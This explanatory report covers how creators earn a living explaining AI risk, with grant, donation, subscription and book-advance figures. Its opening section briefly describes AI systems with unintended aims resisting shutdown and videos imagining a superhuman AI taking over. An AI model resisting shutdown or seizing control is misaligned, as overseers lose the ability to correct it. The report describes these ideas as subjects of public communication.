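# Making a living by explaining AI risk on YouTube, podcasts, newsletters and in books

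## Who explains AI risk for a living, and in what formats

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, up to a loss of human control over the technology or human extinction. A few people earn some or all of their living by explaining this risk to the public through their own video channels, podcasts, newsletters and books. They come from many trades. The newer creators who listened to Shapira's (2026) talk *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* included a former lawyer, a newsroom journalist, a book reviewer from TikTok and an engineer who had built autonomous ships for the military.

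Their central warning is that people could lose control of AI. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody yet has a dependable way to give such a system the aims its makers want. A system with other aims would have reason to resist shutdown, and a capable enough one might succeed. Creators call the extreme case, a danger to the whole species, existential risk. Many also cover nearer harms, such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Experts disagree about how likely the extreme case is. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in April 2026, reported that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that such a danger is imminent. They think the forecasts overrate existing systems and underrate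 the complexity of the real world. Some of the people who build the technology are more frightened. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the builders earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI then issued warnings too.

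An independent creator is someone who publishes under their own name or channel and does not work for a newsroom, an AI lab or a campaign group. A person who lives entirely on one foundation's grants still counts, because the term refers to employment. Two well-known channels are harder to classify. Rational Animations is a grant-funded animation studio with a staff and budget far larger than one person could manage. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, and its presenter and producers draw salaries from the charity. Both channels are useful comparisons for cost and reach, but neither shows whether an individual can make a living from this work.

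The boundary between independent creators and people who make material with organisations is getting harder to draw. The Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco training programme for creators, introduced its second group in *Meet the Fellows* in 2026. Six of the fourteen fellows were to spend the programme making material with an outside organisation, including the Center for AI Safety and the research group Apart Research. A fellow might do this for ten weeks and then return to their own channel.

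### What one episode takes

Creators divide video into long-form, which runs several minutes or more, and short-form, which runs from seconds to a few minutes and is made for feeds such as TikTok. Formats, both in video and in other media, differ mostly in how much work each piece takes and how many people share that work.

The oldest format is the solo explainer, in which one person talks the viewer through a single idea. Robert Miles is the standard example. His subjects include the orthogonality thesis (a system can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal), instrumental convergence (very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown) and inner misalignment (training can leave a system with a goal other than the one its trainers were rewarding). The main cost is the presenter's time. In September 2025 Chen and Abramovitch,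 in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared several channels' spending with how much they are watched. They put Miles's spending at roughly $100,000 a year, a guess based on his known grants and made before he had replied to them.

Some video makers explain AI risk through stories, as films do. By April 2026 Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, had decided to move away from industry news toward stories, including scenarios in which a superhuman AI takes over the world, according to the Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A May 2026 video is billed as the first 48 hours of an AI civil war. Social Discovery's channel statistics page, *Species*, shows one video about every 28 days, with an average length of 18 minutes. Spartz had told Chen and Abramovitch that all his videos up to September 2025 had cost $100,000, plus about a year of his own time, which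 he valued at the same amount. If a year's work at the later pace also costs about $200,000 in total, each video costs about $15,000. AI in Context spent about $126,000 on a single film, counting staff time. Fiction is rarer. Suzy Shepherd wrote and made *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film, which the video maker Michaël Trazzi believed cost less than $20,000, according to his *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025).

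Simple animation needs no set, camera crew or on-screen presenter. The creator behind Siliconversations works this way. One of his best-known videos, from May 2025, is almost entirely an appeal to viewers to email their political representatives, which he shows takes 17 seconds. He has published no costing comparable to Spartz's. He has said that the career can be very lonely, especially at the beginning.

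Short clips take less work each but have to be made much more often. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT and approaches AI through jobs and working life, challenged herself to post daily and had made 247 videos by day 233. Trazzi also tried to publish one TikTok a day. When he ran out of his own footage, he began cutting clips from other people's interviews, and these reached far more people than what he had filmed himself.

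The debate show is the format whose labour is best documented, because Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who started Doom Debates in 2024, has described his work in detail. He asks guests for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to AI ending in catastrophe, and then tries to change their minds. His own figure is about 50 percent. Most of the newer creators he spoke to in February 2026 put theirs between 10 and 40 percent, and one had never formed a view. These figures are guesses, and there is no agreed method for making them. A typical episode takes about twelve hours to edit. Before he meets a guest who has written a lot, Shapira may spend eight hours or more listening to their articles and interviews and outlining quotations to put to them. Roughly half his episodes need this much preparation. He and his producer, Ori Nagel, then spend a couple of hours on the opening minute,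 because half the audience or more leaves during it. Only about one in ten of the guests he invites publicly on X accepts.

An interview podcast takes similar preparation but is less confrontational, and the two formats overlap. When Shapira hosts someone he agrees with, he expects about four-fifths interview and one-fifth debate. Nathan Labenz's Cognitive Revolution is a long-running interview podcast. In *AI AMA*, an episode of about two hours, Labenz moves from existential risk to AI consciousness to practical advice on using AI. The episode's web page includes a full transcript and credits an outside production company. Labenz confirmed to Chen and Abramovitch that production had cost around $250,000 over a couple of years, plus about the same amount for his own pay. He also suggested that the audio-only version brings him more engagement than YouTube does, so YouTube figures alone undercount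 his podcast.

Newsletters need the least equipment. Zvi Mowshowitz, probably the best-known newsletter writer on AI risk, publishes very long roundups of AI news with his own commentary, and nearly all the work is reading and writing. Other newsletters are narrower, such as those that explain new safety research papers to people who wouldn't read the papers themselves. A book takes years of thought to write and, by Abramovitch's rough figure, about a thousand minutes to read. The most important one here is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, so neither is a clear case of an independent creator.

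Audiences use more than one format. Trazzi first came across *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how a race to build advanced AI could end in disaster, through a podcast interview with two of its writers. He then read the text, watched Spartz's version and later the one by AI in Context, and felt that each had added something. He takes this as a reason to compare a creator with others in the same format. A daily clip and a two-hour interview reach people at different stages of interest, so ranking them together is of little use.

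### From a few hobbyists to organised recruitment

Before 2023 hardly anyone explained AI risk for a living. Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made his first videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, before he opened his own. Greenberg (2021) introduced him in *AI Safety and Solutions* as a science communicator focused on AI safety. Grants supported him and Rational Animations. In November 2023 the podcast host Soroush Pour interviewed Miles and called his channel the most popular video series on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. A few people later told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety at least partly because of Miles's videos.

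The audience for AI risk grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Shapira was then known mainly for his Twitter posts, and his warnings spread widely while the chatbot was new and readers had not yet formed an opinion. Before he had a show, he debated technology enthusiasts live online, led chants at protests and appeared on television to argue the worried side. He made Doom Debates alone and unpaid for its first year, living on his savings and income from his company. Spartz built up Species around the same time.

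In 2025 and 2026, organisations started recruiting people to explain AI risk to the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors had spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Some of the groups they had influenced now turned to the general public. ControlAI, a British non-profit, began paying established YouTubers for videos, and the Future of Life Institute, an American one, opened a fund for creators. Akshay Singh and Austin Chen founded the Frame Fellowship, whose first eleven fellows arrived in January 2026. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Singh argued that the field lacked people who could hold an audience. That July, nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into a Berkeley conference centre for a month-long camp partly funded by MIRI. Transformer's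 account of the camp, *Plz Don't Kill Us*, lists an opera singer, a law student from Chile and a fashion creator with 1.3 million followers among the participants. The organisers required a video every day, but it did not have to mention AI.

### Who counts

Recruitment on this scale has made it harder to tell who belongs to the field. The fashion creator posted about a security breach at an AI company during her stay. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, made a paid video with ControlAI and has interviewed critics of the industry, but he leans toward thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly. Few people would call either of them an AI risk communicator for this work.

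Dwarkesh Patel is the one people argue about including. He hosts a long-form interview podcast followed by AI researchers and other influential people, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander went on it to explain *AI 2027*. Chen wanted him in the comparison of channels because of whom he reaches. Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes deal with AI safety, and because nobody named him when Abramovitch informally asked people to list AI safety YouTubers. That survey is weak evidence because it relied on memory. In a comment on the study, Trazzi pointed out that Miles may come to mind first because he was the earliest and shows his face. People could just as easily forget someone whose show covers many subjects. Trazzi groups Patel with Labenz as a host of technical podcasts that help the cause.

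Chen's test suits a donor who wants to know which conversations shape powerful people's views, but Abramovitch's is better for judging whether people can make a living by explaining AI risk. Patel's success is little evidence either way, because he can fill his programme with other subjects and keep his audience, while the channels run by Miles, Spartz and Shapira depend on AI risk.

### Grants, audiences and advertisers

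These creators get money from grants, their audiences and advertising. Grants come from foundations and individual donors, sometimes through regrantors such as Abramovitch, who each receive a budget to give out at their own discretion. Audiences pay through donations, subscriptions and book purchases. Advertising includes the ads a platform places around a video, the sponsors a creator mentions in it, and commissioned videos, for which the creator and the paying organisation agree on the subject and sometimes the script.

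Creators often discuss advertising in terms of CPM and RPM. CPM (cost per mille, or thousand) is what advertisers pay per thousand ad showings or monetised plays, before the platform takes its share. RPM (revenue per mille) is what the creator receives per thousand views, including views without ads, after the platform takes its share. Suppose a video gets 100,000 views, ads run on half of them, and the CPM is $10. Advertisers then pay $500. If the platform keeps 45 percent, the creator receives $275, and the RPM is $2.75. A creator who budgeted for $10 per thousand views would expect $1,000, nearly four times the real income. Writers on the subject often confuse the two measures. Chen and Abramovitch, for example, define CPM as the cost per thousand views.

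Most channels are not charities, so their donors get no tax relief. A fiscal sponsor solves this. It is a registered charity that accepts tax-deductible donations on a project's behalf and passes the money on. Manifund, the grant platform where Chen works, does this for Doom Debates. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, a 2026 appeal, the show's host, Shapira, set out a production budget of $150,000 a year, including $120,000 for Nagel's salary, and promised to draw no income himself through 2027. He has said that if the donations stop, he will carry on alone with fewer episodes, lower quality and fewer prominent guests.

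## Grants: who gives them, how much, and on what terms

Robert Miles's grants provide the best public record of how a creator gets funded, because his funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, published its reasons as well as the amounts. The fund pools donations, which a small committee gives to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) handled the fund's legal side and could refuse any grant the committee recommended.

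### From application to renewal

The fund took applications in rounds. For the round that paid out in March 2019, it accepted them for about a month, then reopened for another two weeks because it had received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. That donation equalled about four-fifths of the $875,150 the fund gave away in the round.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on that grant round, quotes from Miles's application. The extract lists three goals but no target number of videos or views. Miles wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real and growing field with hard unsolved problems and jobs to fill. He also wanted to give people in the field something to share instead of technical documents that nobody would read. Finally, he wanted to make himself study the research so that he could one day become a technical researcher.

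The committee decided by independent votes and discussion, and the member keenest on a grant usually wrote up the reasons. For Miles this was Oliver Habryka, who also worked on the online forum LessWrong. Habryka knew of nobody else in the field who had put serious effort into getting better at video. Miles's own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for Computerphile often passed 100,000. Habryka also liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, kept it out of politics, asked researchers at DeepMind and MIRI which ideas needed better explanations, and did not sacrifice accuracy for views. In the previous round Miles had asked for money to make videos for RAISE, an AI safety teaching project, but Habryka doubted the project and thought Miles should concentrate on his own videos.

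The fund gave him $39,000 on loose terms. He had to spend it on the project he had applied for "in some fashion" and meet CEA's legal requirements, but he could keep working with RAISE if he thought that was more valuable. But CEA refused another applicant on legal grounds, then refused a revised request because it fell outside the fund's usual scope. A private donor who knew of the application paid for that project instead.

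In September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) announced a second grant to Miles, of $60,000, for making videos and helping AI safety organisations with their communications. Habryka treated it mostly as a renewal. Miles's average views had grown about fivefold, and Habryka would not have been surprised if more than 15 percent of the people who discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through him, though he didn't know how much engagement the views represented. He saw at least a 5 percent chance that it was a bad time for the field to grow, since bad ideas might spread or unsuitable people might join, but he trusted Miles to change course if so. His case for renewal drew on Miles's published videos and their audience, so a creator's public work can serve as a progress report.

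A reader of the 2020 announcement objected that Miles had published only four videos on his own channel in the past year, plus three for Computerphile. The reader suspected that the fund could find someone equally good at explaining basic ideas who would make many more. At that pace, if the $60,000 had to cover a year, each video on his own channel would have cost $15,000. An employee of EA Funds, the programme that ran the fund, replied that Miles also produced a podcast version of a research newsletter, and that most YouTubers would probably distort the ideas and might do more harm than good. The employee added that the fund chose among applicants and did not seek out others. The reader was only partly convinced, but conceded that videos might take longer to make than they appeared to. The objection has some force, because a committee that only reviews applications cannot know whether a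 faster presenter exists, although in 2020 there were few people to compare Miles with.

Two larger grants followed, of $82,000 in 2022 and $121,575 in 2023. The four grants total $302,575, which fits the roughly $300,000 that Chen and Abramovitch found on the Donations List Website. They divided that total by three years to get their estimate of $100,000 a year. Averaged over the five calendar years from 2019 to 2023, it is about $60,000 a year.

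Not every grant in Miles's name was income for him. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists another $54,962 to him for additional fellows at AISafety.info, a site that introduces people to AI risk. An estimate of a creator's salary based on grants has to exclude such money.

### How the awards compare with a salary

The Long-Term Future Fund had a rule of thumb for pay, especially for new applicants. A manager estimated what the person would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to work, and compared the request with 70 percent of that figure. If the two were close, the fund paid the amount requested. Otherwise, the manager considered adjusting it, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The managers wanted to pay enough for people to leave better-paid jobs, but not so much that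 grants attracted people hoping for easy money with little supervision.

For a video maker who could earn $100,000 in industry, the suggested grant under the rule is $70,000, without health insurance or an office. Habryka thought self-employed people should receive 20 to 40 percent more than employees, to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, a $70,000 grant is worth about as much as a salary of $50,000 to $58,000.

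The $82,000 Miles received in 2022 to explain research was close to what the fund paid people to do it. Bergal and colleagues list one-year research stipends of $80,000, $96,000 and $100,000 from the same period. His first grant, $39,000, was far smaller, and came to $26,000 a year if it had to last the 18 months until the second.

Other awards to individuals look more like part-time pay. In January 2023 the fund gave Daniel Filan $23,544 for twelve more episodes of AXRP, a podcast on which he interviews AI safety researchers. The grant worked out to $1,962 per episode and covered his time, hosting, editing and transcription. Filan had submitted survey data on how people rated the podcast against other resources, but the fund manager did not look at it closely because she had listened to several episodes and already favoured the grant. In the same month Jérémy Perret received $24,800 for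 outreach in France through video, audio, text and events.

Michaël Trazzi's grant through Manifund paid him $2,000 a week to make short videos, as he explained in a comment on Chen and Abramovitch. They had put his costs at $24,000, but he had worked only four full weeks by then, so the right figure was $8,000. A full year at that rate would pay $104,000, slightly more than the $100,000 at which Drew Spartz valued a year of his own time. But $24,000 would last only twelve weeks, so a grant can pay a good rate without providing a year's income.

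### A studio's grants and the collapse of FTX

Rational Animations told Chen and Abramovitch that it had received $4,395,132 in grants, more than fourteen times the total of Miles's four. Their earlier estimate from public records was about a fifth lower. They had traced $2.785 million to Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which is now called Coefficient Giving, and $400,000 to the FTX Future Fund, then added about a tenth for smaller donors.

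About 63 percent of the confirmed total came from Open Philanthropy and 9 percent from the FTX Future Fund. A studio needs a donor on this scale because it has to pay staff. If that donor left, the studio might have to lay people off, whereas Miles could respond to a drop in funding by making fewer videos.

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, stopped making grants as soon as the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. This also hurt people who had never taken money from FTX, because the projects it had funded needed new funders and the remaining funders had less to give. At the end of 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for proposals. By its managers' own scoring, 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard.

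By the summer of 2023 the fund was short of cash. Bergal and colleagues reported reserves of $992,870 on July 3, and the fund had spent about $1 million a month that spring. The managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40 percent of the grants that met their standard, so even applicants with good proposals could not be sure of getting money. Habryka was undecided about whether the fund should pay everyone much less so that it could survive the next shock, even if talented people left as a result.

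### Who funds creators in 2026

The Future of Life Institute runs the clearest scheme for independent creators. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the programme is for creators with an existing following and a strong idea for reaching new audiences. The institute prefers those who would cover AI safety regularly. Its examples include a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter that explains new safety papers, and a short series on jobs from an established education channel. People anywhere in the world can apply at any time of year. Recipients must tell their audience about the funding, in whatever way suits the platform.

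The programme had funded 30 projects by April 2026, its head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The institute doesn't publish the size of individual awards, but if it had spent the planned amount for a full year, the average would be $40,000 per project. That would pay for a short series or several months' work, but it would not replace a year's salary for most people in the United States. Individual awards presumably varied widely.

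In September 2026 the institute began giving priority to three subjects: what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to move to a path that favours people; new risks, harms and incidents involving advanced AI; and the ways people could lose control of it. It also warned that reviews were taking longer than usual. A creator planning an explainer on another subject, such as how researchers look inside neural networks, may now be at a disadvantage. It is harder to establish whether such lists also influence what creators say.

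The institute also makes larger grants to organisations. In May 2026 it announced $250,000, equal to two and a half months of the accelerator's planned budget, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. In October the Center for AI Safety (2026) launched three initiatives aimed partly at creators and the music industry, though these may mobilise creators without paying them.

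The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn gives money, has supported creators less directly. The marketing firm Winsome Marketing reported on its blog that a 2026 programme for 100 creators posting daily had raised about 60 percent of its $800,000 goal, or $480,000, through the fund and MIRI. The programme was probably the July camp in Berkeley. The firm did not say how much each funder had given. Grants like this go to the organisers, and creators benefit from what the money is spent on.

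Applicants to Manifund post a public page that describes the project and shows how much it has raised, and both regrantors and ordinary donors can contribute. Creators may also receive Manifund money indirectly, through schemes that pay them to cover AI safety. The organisers of one such scheme said on a Manifund page that they had more than 100 further candidates but lacked the budget to pay market rates.

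Past success doesn't guarantee funding on a public site such as Manifund. In *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA asked for the cost of one full-time employee for three to six months. It had advised YouTubers on videos that drew millions of views, including one with more than 4 million. A development copy of Manifund's site lists the request as unfunded, with nothing raised. That copy may not match the live site, so this is only tentative evidence that the appeal failed. When a project does fail to raise money on a public site, later donors can see that.

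### What grants buy, and how hard they are to get

The main advantage of a grant is that it pays creators for their time before they can earn money from an audience. Miles could spend months on a video without worrying whether it would earn back its cost, and Filan could interview researchers for a small specialist audience. Habryka liked that Miles was not simply trying to get as many viewers as possible, but an advertiser probably wouldn't.

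Grants probably protect a creator from having to maximise views on every video, but someone whose audience never grows would struggle to renew one. Habryka quoted view counts both times he recommended Miles, and the accelerator wants people who already have a following. A beginner without a following has a better chance at a fellowship that pays a stipend.

Grants are also short. Most of the individual stipends that Bergal and colleagues list run for three to twelve months, so a creator who depends on them may have to start the next application soon after the last one succeeds. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, which is tolerable for planning a year's work but much too slow for a video about this week's news. Applicants at least no longer have to wait for a deadline, because the fund adopted rolling applications in 2021 (Bergal,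 Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*).

Nobody has published a rejection rate for creators. The nearest figures are acceptance rates for all applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund, most of whom were researchers. The fund accepted 54 percent of the proposals it fully assessed in late 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021). From January 2022 to April 2023, it accepted 50 percent of those it fully assessed, or 37.4 percent of all applications, about a quarter of which the managers turned down without a full assessment.

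The odds had probably worsened by the end of that period, because the fund had raised its standard and applications had grown from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The 50 percent figure combines grants from before and after the standard rose. These figures are also a poor guide to a creator's chances in 2026, because in the more than three years since, far more people have started making videos about AI risk and new funders have appeared.

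There are fewer donors than funders, because some funders get their money from the same source. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and was also the largest known backer of Rational Animations. If Moskovitz had lost interest in AI risk that year, the studio and many individual grantees would have been in trouble. The fund's managers saw this danger and were trying to make the fund more independent.

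Tallinn's money has also passed through several organisations. In 2021 he gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, when a typical payout was about $1 million. By 2019, both he and Open Philanthropy had backed MIRI, which helped pay for the Berkeley camp. The same donor could therefore have contributed to both a creator's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and their place at the camp, though the two might appear to be separate sources of support.

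## Donations, paid subscriptions and book sales

Creators can also ask their audience to pay them directly. They have no grant committee to satisfy, but they depend on audience members with money to spare. Doom Debates has published unusually full financial accounts. Its host, Liron Shapira, applied to the Future of Life Institute's media programme but had received nothing from it by February 2026, although he knew two of the institute's founders personally. His viewers have paid for nearly everything.

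### Doom Debates and its largest donor

At first Shapira spent about $250 a month, mostly his own money, on contractors who made clips and thumbnails. After about a year, a viewer gave the show one Bitcoin. Shapira told the Frame fellows that he took this as a sign to invest properly, so he immediately hired Nagel and paid professionals to build a studio. He also began asking viewers for money, and about six months later, by February 2026, 25 had donated.

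*Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, Shapira's fundraising page for the show on Manifund, lists 78 donors, who together had given more than $250,000 by the autumn of 2026. One gave $200,000, and three others gave $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000. Another 22 gave between $1,000 and $5,000 each, and 52 gave between $10 and $500 each. These amounts add up to between about $268,000 and $381,000, so the largest donor supplied at least half of the money and perhaps three-quarters. The 52 smallest donors made up two-thirds of the list, but even if each had given $500, their donations would have paid for only about two months of production.

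The show spends $12,500 a month, and in August 2026 it was $50,000 short of what it needed to reach the end of the year. Shapira told his newsletter readers that this was probably the most useful time to give, because he expected new sources of funding for work on AI risk to appear within months. By September 3 the gap had closed, and Shapira (2026) wrote that Daniel Brockman had donated $50,000. The largest donor's total on the updated list is $50,000 higher than in August, and the list has no separate gift of that size, so Brockman was probably already the largest donor. The number of donors grew only from 70 to 78.

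After that gift, Doom Debates had about $50,000 in the bank, enough for the four months to the end of December but not for 2027. The show therefore depends on one person about as heavily as Rational Animations has depended on Open Philanthropy. At the present budget, all the other donors' gifts combined would have funded the show for five to fourteen months.

Shapira chose to ask for large sums because small ones could not pay for a producer. Viewers who give $1,000 or more become "mission partners" and can join a private chat group to see early episodes, discuss strategy and help shape the show. Covering a year's production would take 150 gifts of $1,000 or 3,000 gifts of $50. He says shows rarely address their viewers as people with thousands of dollars to give away, but he was speaking to the few who could, some of whom had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. The approach worked, since 26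 of the 78 donors have given at least $1,000.

Few creators could copy this. Shapira told the fellows that he did not expect them to receive a gift like the Bitcoin. His show attracts people who work in technology and already take AI risk seriously, and some of them are rich. A TikTok account about AI and jobs might reach far more people but none who could give $50,000. Listing a project on Manifund does not replace the need for a devoted audience either. Shapira had raised a few thousand dollars through the site's own fundraising drives, but most of the money on his page came from viewers he had sent there.

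Donations are also irregular. One repeat donor, Watson, gave $2,000, then $1,000 about two months later, then $500 about five months after that. This is only one person's record, but a creator who had budgeted for another $2,000 each time would have been $2,500 short. Another viewer wanted to give $50 to $100 every month, but the only regular payment Shapira could take was a $10 subscription. If 20 viewers had each given $75 a month, the show would have received $18,000 a year, nearly four times what its subscriptions earn.

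Doom Debates provides a living for its producer but not its host. If Shapira paid himself the same as Nagel, the budget would rise to $270,000 a year, about as much as viewers have given in the show's entire history. The show demonstrates that an audience can pay for a professional production, but it is weak evidence that a host without other income could live on donations.

### How many subscribers make a salary

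Paid subscriptions spread the cost among many more people and bring in money every month. Three hundred subscribers paying $5 a month pay $18,000 a year in total, and about $14,500 of that reaches the writer. Substack is more encouraging on its page *Make money doing the work you believe in*, where it tells writers that a few hundred subscribers at that price can replace a salary.

Substack takes 10 percent of each subscription payment. Stripe, which processes the payments, takes 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, and another 0.7 percent for recurring payments. In *Substack for Course Creators*, Crystal gives these rates as listed on Substack's and Stripe's own pages in August 2026. Crystal's company sells a rival service, but the sums are easy to check. From an $8 monthly payment, Substack takes 80 cents and Stripe about 59 cents. The writer keeps $6.61, or about $79 over a year.

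A writer needs about 1,260 paying subscribers to receive $100,000 a year at that price. A common benchmark is that 1 to 3 percent of free subscribers pay, according to *When Should You Turn On Payments on Substack?*, a newsletter by adriennecoach, who advises writers. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. The table applies both ends of that range to several prices.

| Price | Writer keeps, per subscriber per year | Payers needed for $100,000 | Readers needed if 3% pay | Readers needed if 1% pay |
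|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 a month | $48 | 2,070 | 69,000 | 207,000 |
| $8 a month | $79 | 1,260 | 42,000 | 126,000 |
| $10 a month | $100 | 1,000 | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| $80 a year | $69 | 1,450 | 48,000 | 145,000 |

The flat 30-cent charge makes low monthly prices expensive to collect, because Stripe takes it twelve times a year. A writer who charged $96 once a year instead of $8 a month would keep $3.30 more from each subscriber. Most writers discount the annual plan, though, and a writer earns about $10 less from a reader who pays $80 for the year than from one who pays $8 a month for twelve months. In return, the writer gets the money up front and doesn't have to worry about that reader cancelling partway through the year.

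An income of $100,000 from subscribers is worth about as much as a salary of $71,000 to $83,000, by Habryka's estimate of the extra costs of self-employment. The writer also has to replace subscribers who leave. If 3 percent of 1,260 subscribers cancelled each month, that would take 38 new ones a month.

Some newsletters reach this scale. According to Sacra's *Substack Fee Scales With Success*, the newsletter Technically, which explains software to people who don't write it, had about 49,000 subscribers in April 2023, and about 2,000 of them (roughly 4 percent) paid $8 a month or $80 a year. Under the 2026 fees, those subscriptions would leave the writer between $138,000 and $159,000 a year. In *Substack Pricing*, Suto reports paying Substack about $26,700 a year, which implies subscription revenue of about $267,000. Both writers cover subjects that can help readers in their work, so employers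 may pay for some subscriptions, but they have less reason to pay for a newsletter about human extinction.

Substack claims 5 million paid subscriptions, and Stripe counts more than 50,000 active paid publications on the platform, an average of about 100 paid subscriptions each. At $8 a month, that would leave a writer about $7,900 a year after fees. This average may be off, since the two companies may have counted at different times. A typical paid newsletter probably earns less, because a few very large ones pull the average up.

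Doom Debates, an AI risk show whose figures outsiders can examine, earns $4,700 a year from Substack subscriptions at $10 a month, which suggests 40 to 50 paying readers. It had about 1,000 subscribers in February 2026, so perhaps 4 or 5 percent pay, though the list has probably grown since and the true rate may be lower. That rate would be better than the benchmark, but the income covers only 3 percent of the show's budget. At the same income per subscriber, the show would need about 21,000 subscribers to earn $100,000 a year. Shapira's problem is that he has too few subscribers, and he has concluded that $10 subscriptions will not make much difference to a show of his size.

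### Free to read, paid for by a few

The $10 subscription to Doom Debates unlocks no extra episodes. Shapira describes it as a donation that also helps the show's ranking on Substack, and he offers subscribers a free T-shirt. Zvi Mowshowitz's long AI roundups are also free to read. This approach suits people who think the public is in danger, because a paywall would hide the warning from most of the people they want to reach, but it also lets readers stop paying without losing access to anything.

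A paywall gives people a stronger reason to subscribe, but they may not stay. Crystal points out that a new Substack subscriber gets the whole archive on the first day, so a reader can pay for one month, read everything and cancel. The best AI risk writing may be especially vulnerable to this because it stays useful. An explainer on why AI systems might resist shutdown is as helpful to a new reader a year later as it was in its first week. News and commentary keep subscribers longer because there is always another instalment, which gives writers who live on subscriptions a reason to produce more of them.

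Patreon, where supporters pay a creator monthly or buy individual items, costs about the same as Substack. It charges new pages 10 percent, plus 2.9 percent and 30 cents for card processing, according to its *Creator fees overview*. A monthly payment of $8 leaves the creator $6.67, or about $80 a year, before a small charge for each transfer to the creator's bank. The fees total nearly 17 percent, at the top of the 14 to 17 percent range that an independent writer calculated in jatan.space's *Patreon cuts deep inside creators’ pockets*. On a $3 pledge, the 30 cents takes a larger share, and the creator keeps only 77 percent.

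Creators who opened their Patreon pages by August 4, 2025 can keep older platform fees of 5, 8 or 11 percent, depending on their plan. They lose those rates if they take the page down, even briefly, so Patreon's pause function is a better option for someone who needs a break. Patreon also charges 2.5 percent when a supporter pays in a different currency, which matters to a creator in London or Berlin with mostly American viewers.

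When people pay through an iPhone app, Apple can take a larger cut than the platform does. Apple takes 30 percent of eligible payments in Patreon's iPhone app, and Patreon still takes its 10 percent, so a creator who doesn't raise the price keeps $4.80 of an $8 pledge. Apple takes 15 to 30 percent in Substack's iPhone app, but Substack raises the price there by default to protect the writer's share. Creators can avoid Apple's fee by sending people to a web page to subscribe.

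Writers who sell subscriptions to a publication on Substack can't avoid the platform's cut by charging the same readers elsewhere, because its *Publisher Agreement* bars them from collecting payments for that publication through PayPal links or a separate Patreon page. Writers who publish only a free newsletter there can apparently still ask for support on Patreon, as can podcasters who use Substack just to email listeners.

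### What a book pays

With a book, the publisher may pay the author before anyone has bought a copy. This payment, called an advance, is an early payment of royalties, the author's share of each sale. The publisher keeps the royalties until they add up to the advance. The book has then "earned out", and the publisher pays the author any further royalties. If the book never earns out, the author normally still keeps the advance. A literary agent who sold the book usually takes 15 percent of both the advance and the royalties.

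Suppose a publisher pays a $100,000 advance for a $30 hardcover that sells 20,000 copies. A common American contract gives the author 10 percent of the list price on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5 percent on the next 5,000 and 15 percent after that. The royalties are $15,000 on the first 5,000 copies, $18,750 on the next 5,000 and $45,000 on the last 10,000, for a total of $78,750. That is $21,250 less than the advance, so the publisher owes nothing more unless sales pass about 24,700 copies. The agent takes $15,000 of the advance, which leaves the author $85,000.

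Publishers normally pay advances in instalments, from the signing of the contract to publication or later. If the book takes two years to write and another year to come out, an $85,000 payment works out to about $28,000 a year. With no advance, the same 20,000 sales would have brought the author about $67,000 after the agent's share.

Authors have little reliable evidence for predicting their book sales. Willison's *No, Most Books Don't Sell Only a Dozen Copies* corrects a claim, drawn from an antitrust case over a publishing merger, that half of all books sell fewer than a dozen copies. Willison also quotes a similar misreading, which treated one year's sales of every title in a tracking database as the lifetime sales of a typical book. The database includes old books that hardly anyone still buys, so such figures understate a new book's prospects.

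### The campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

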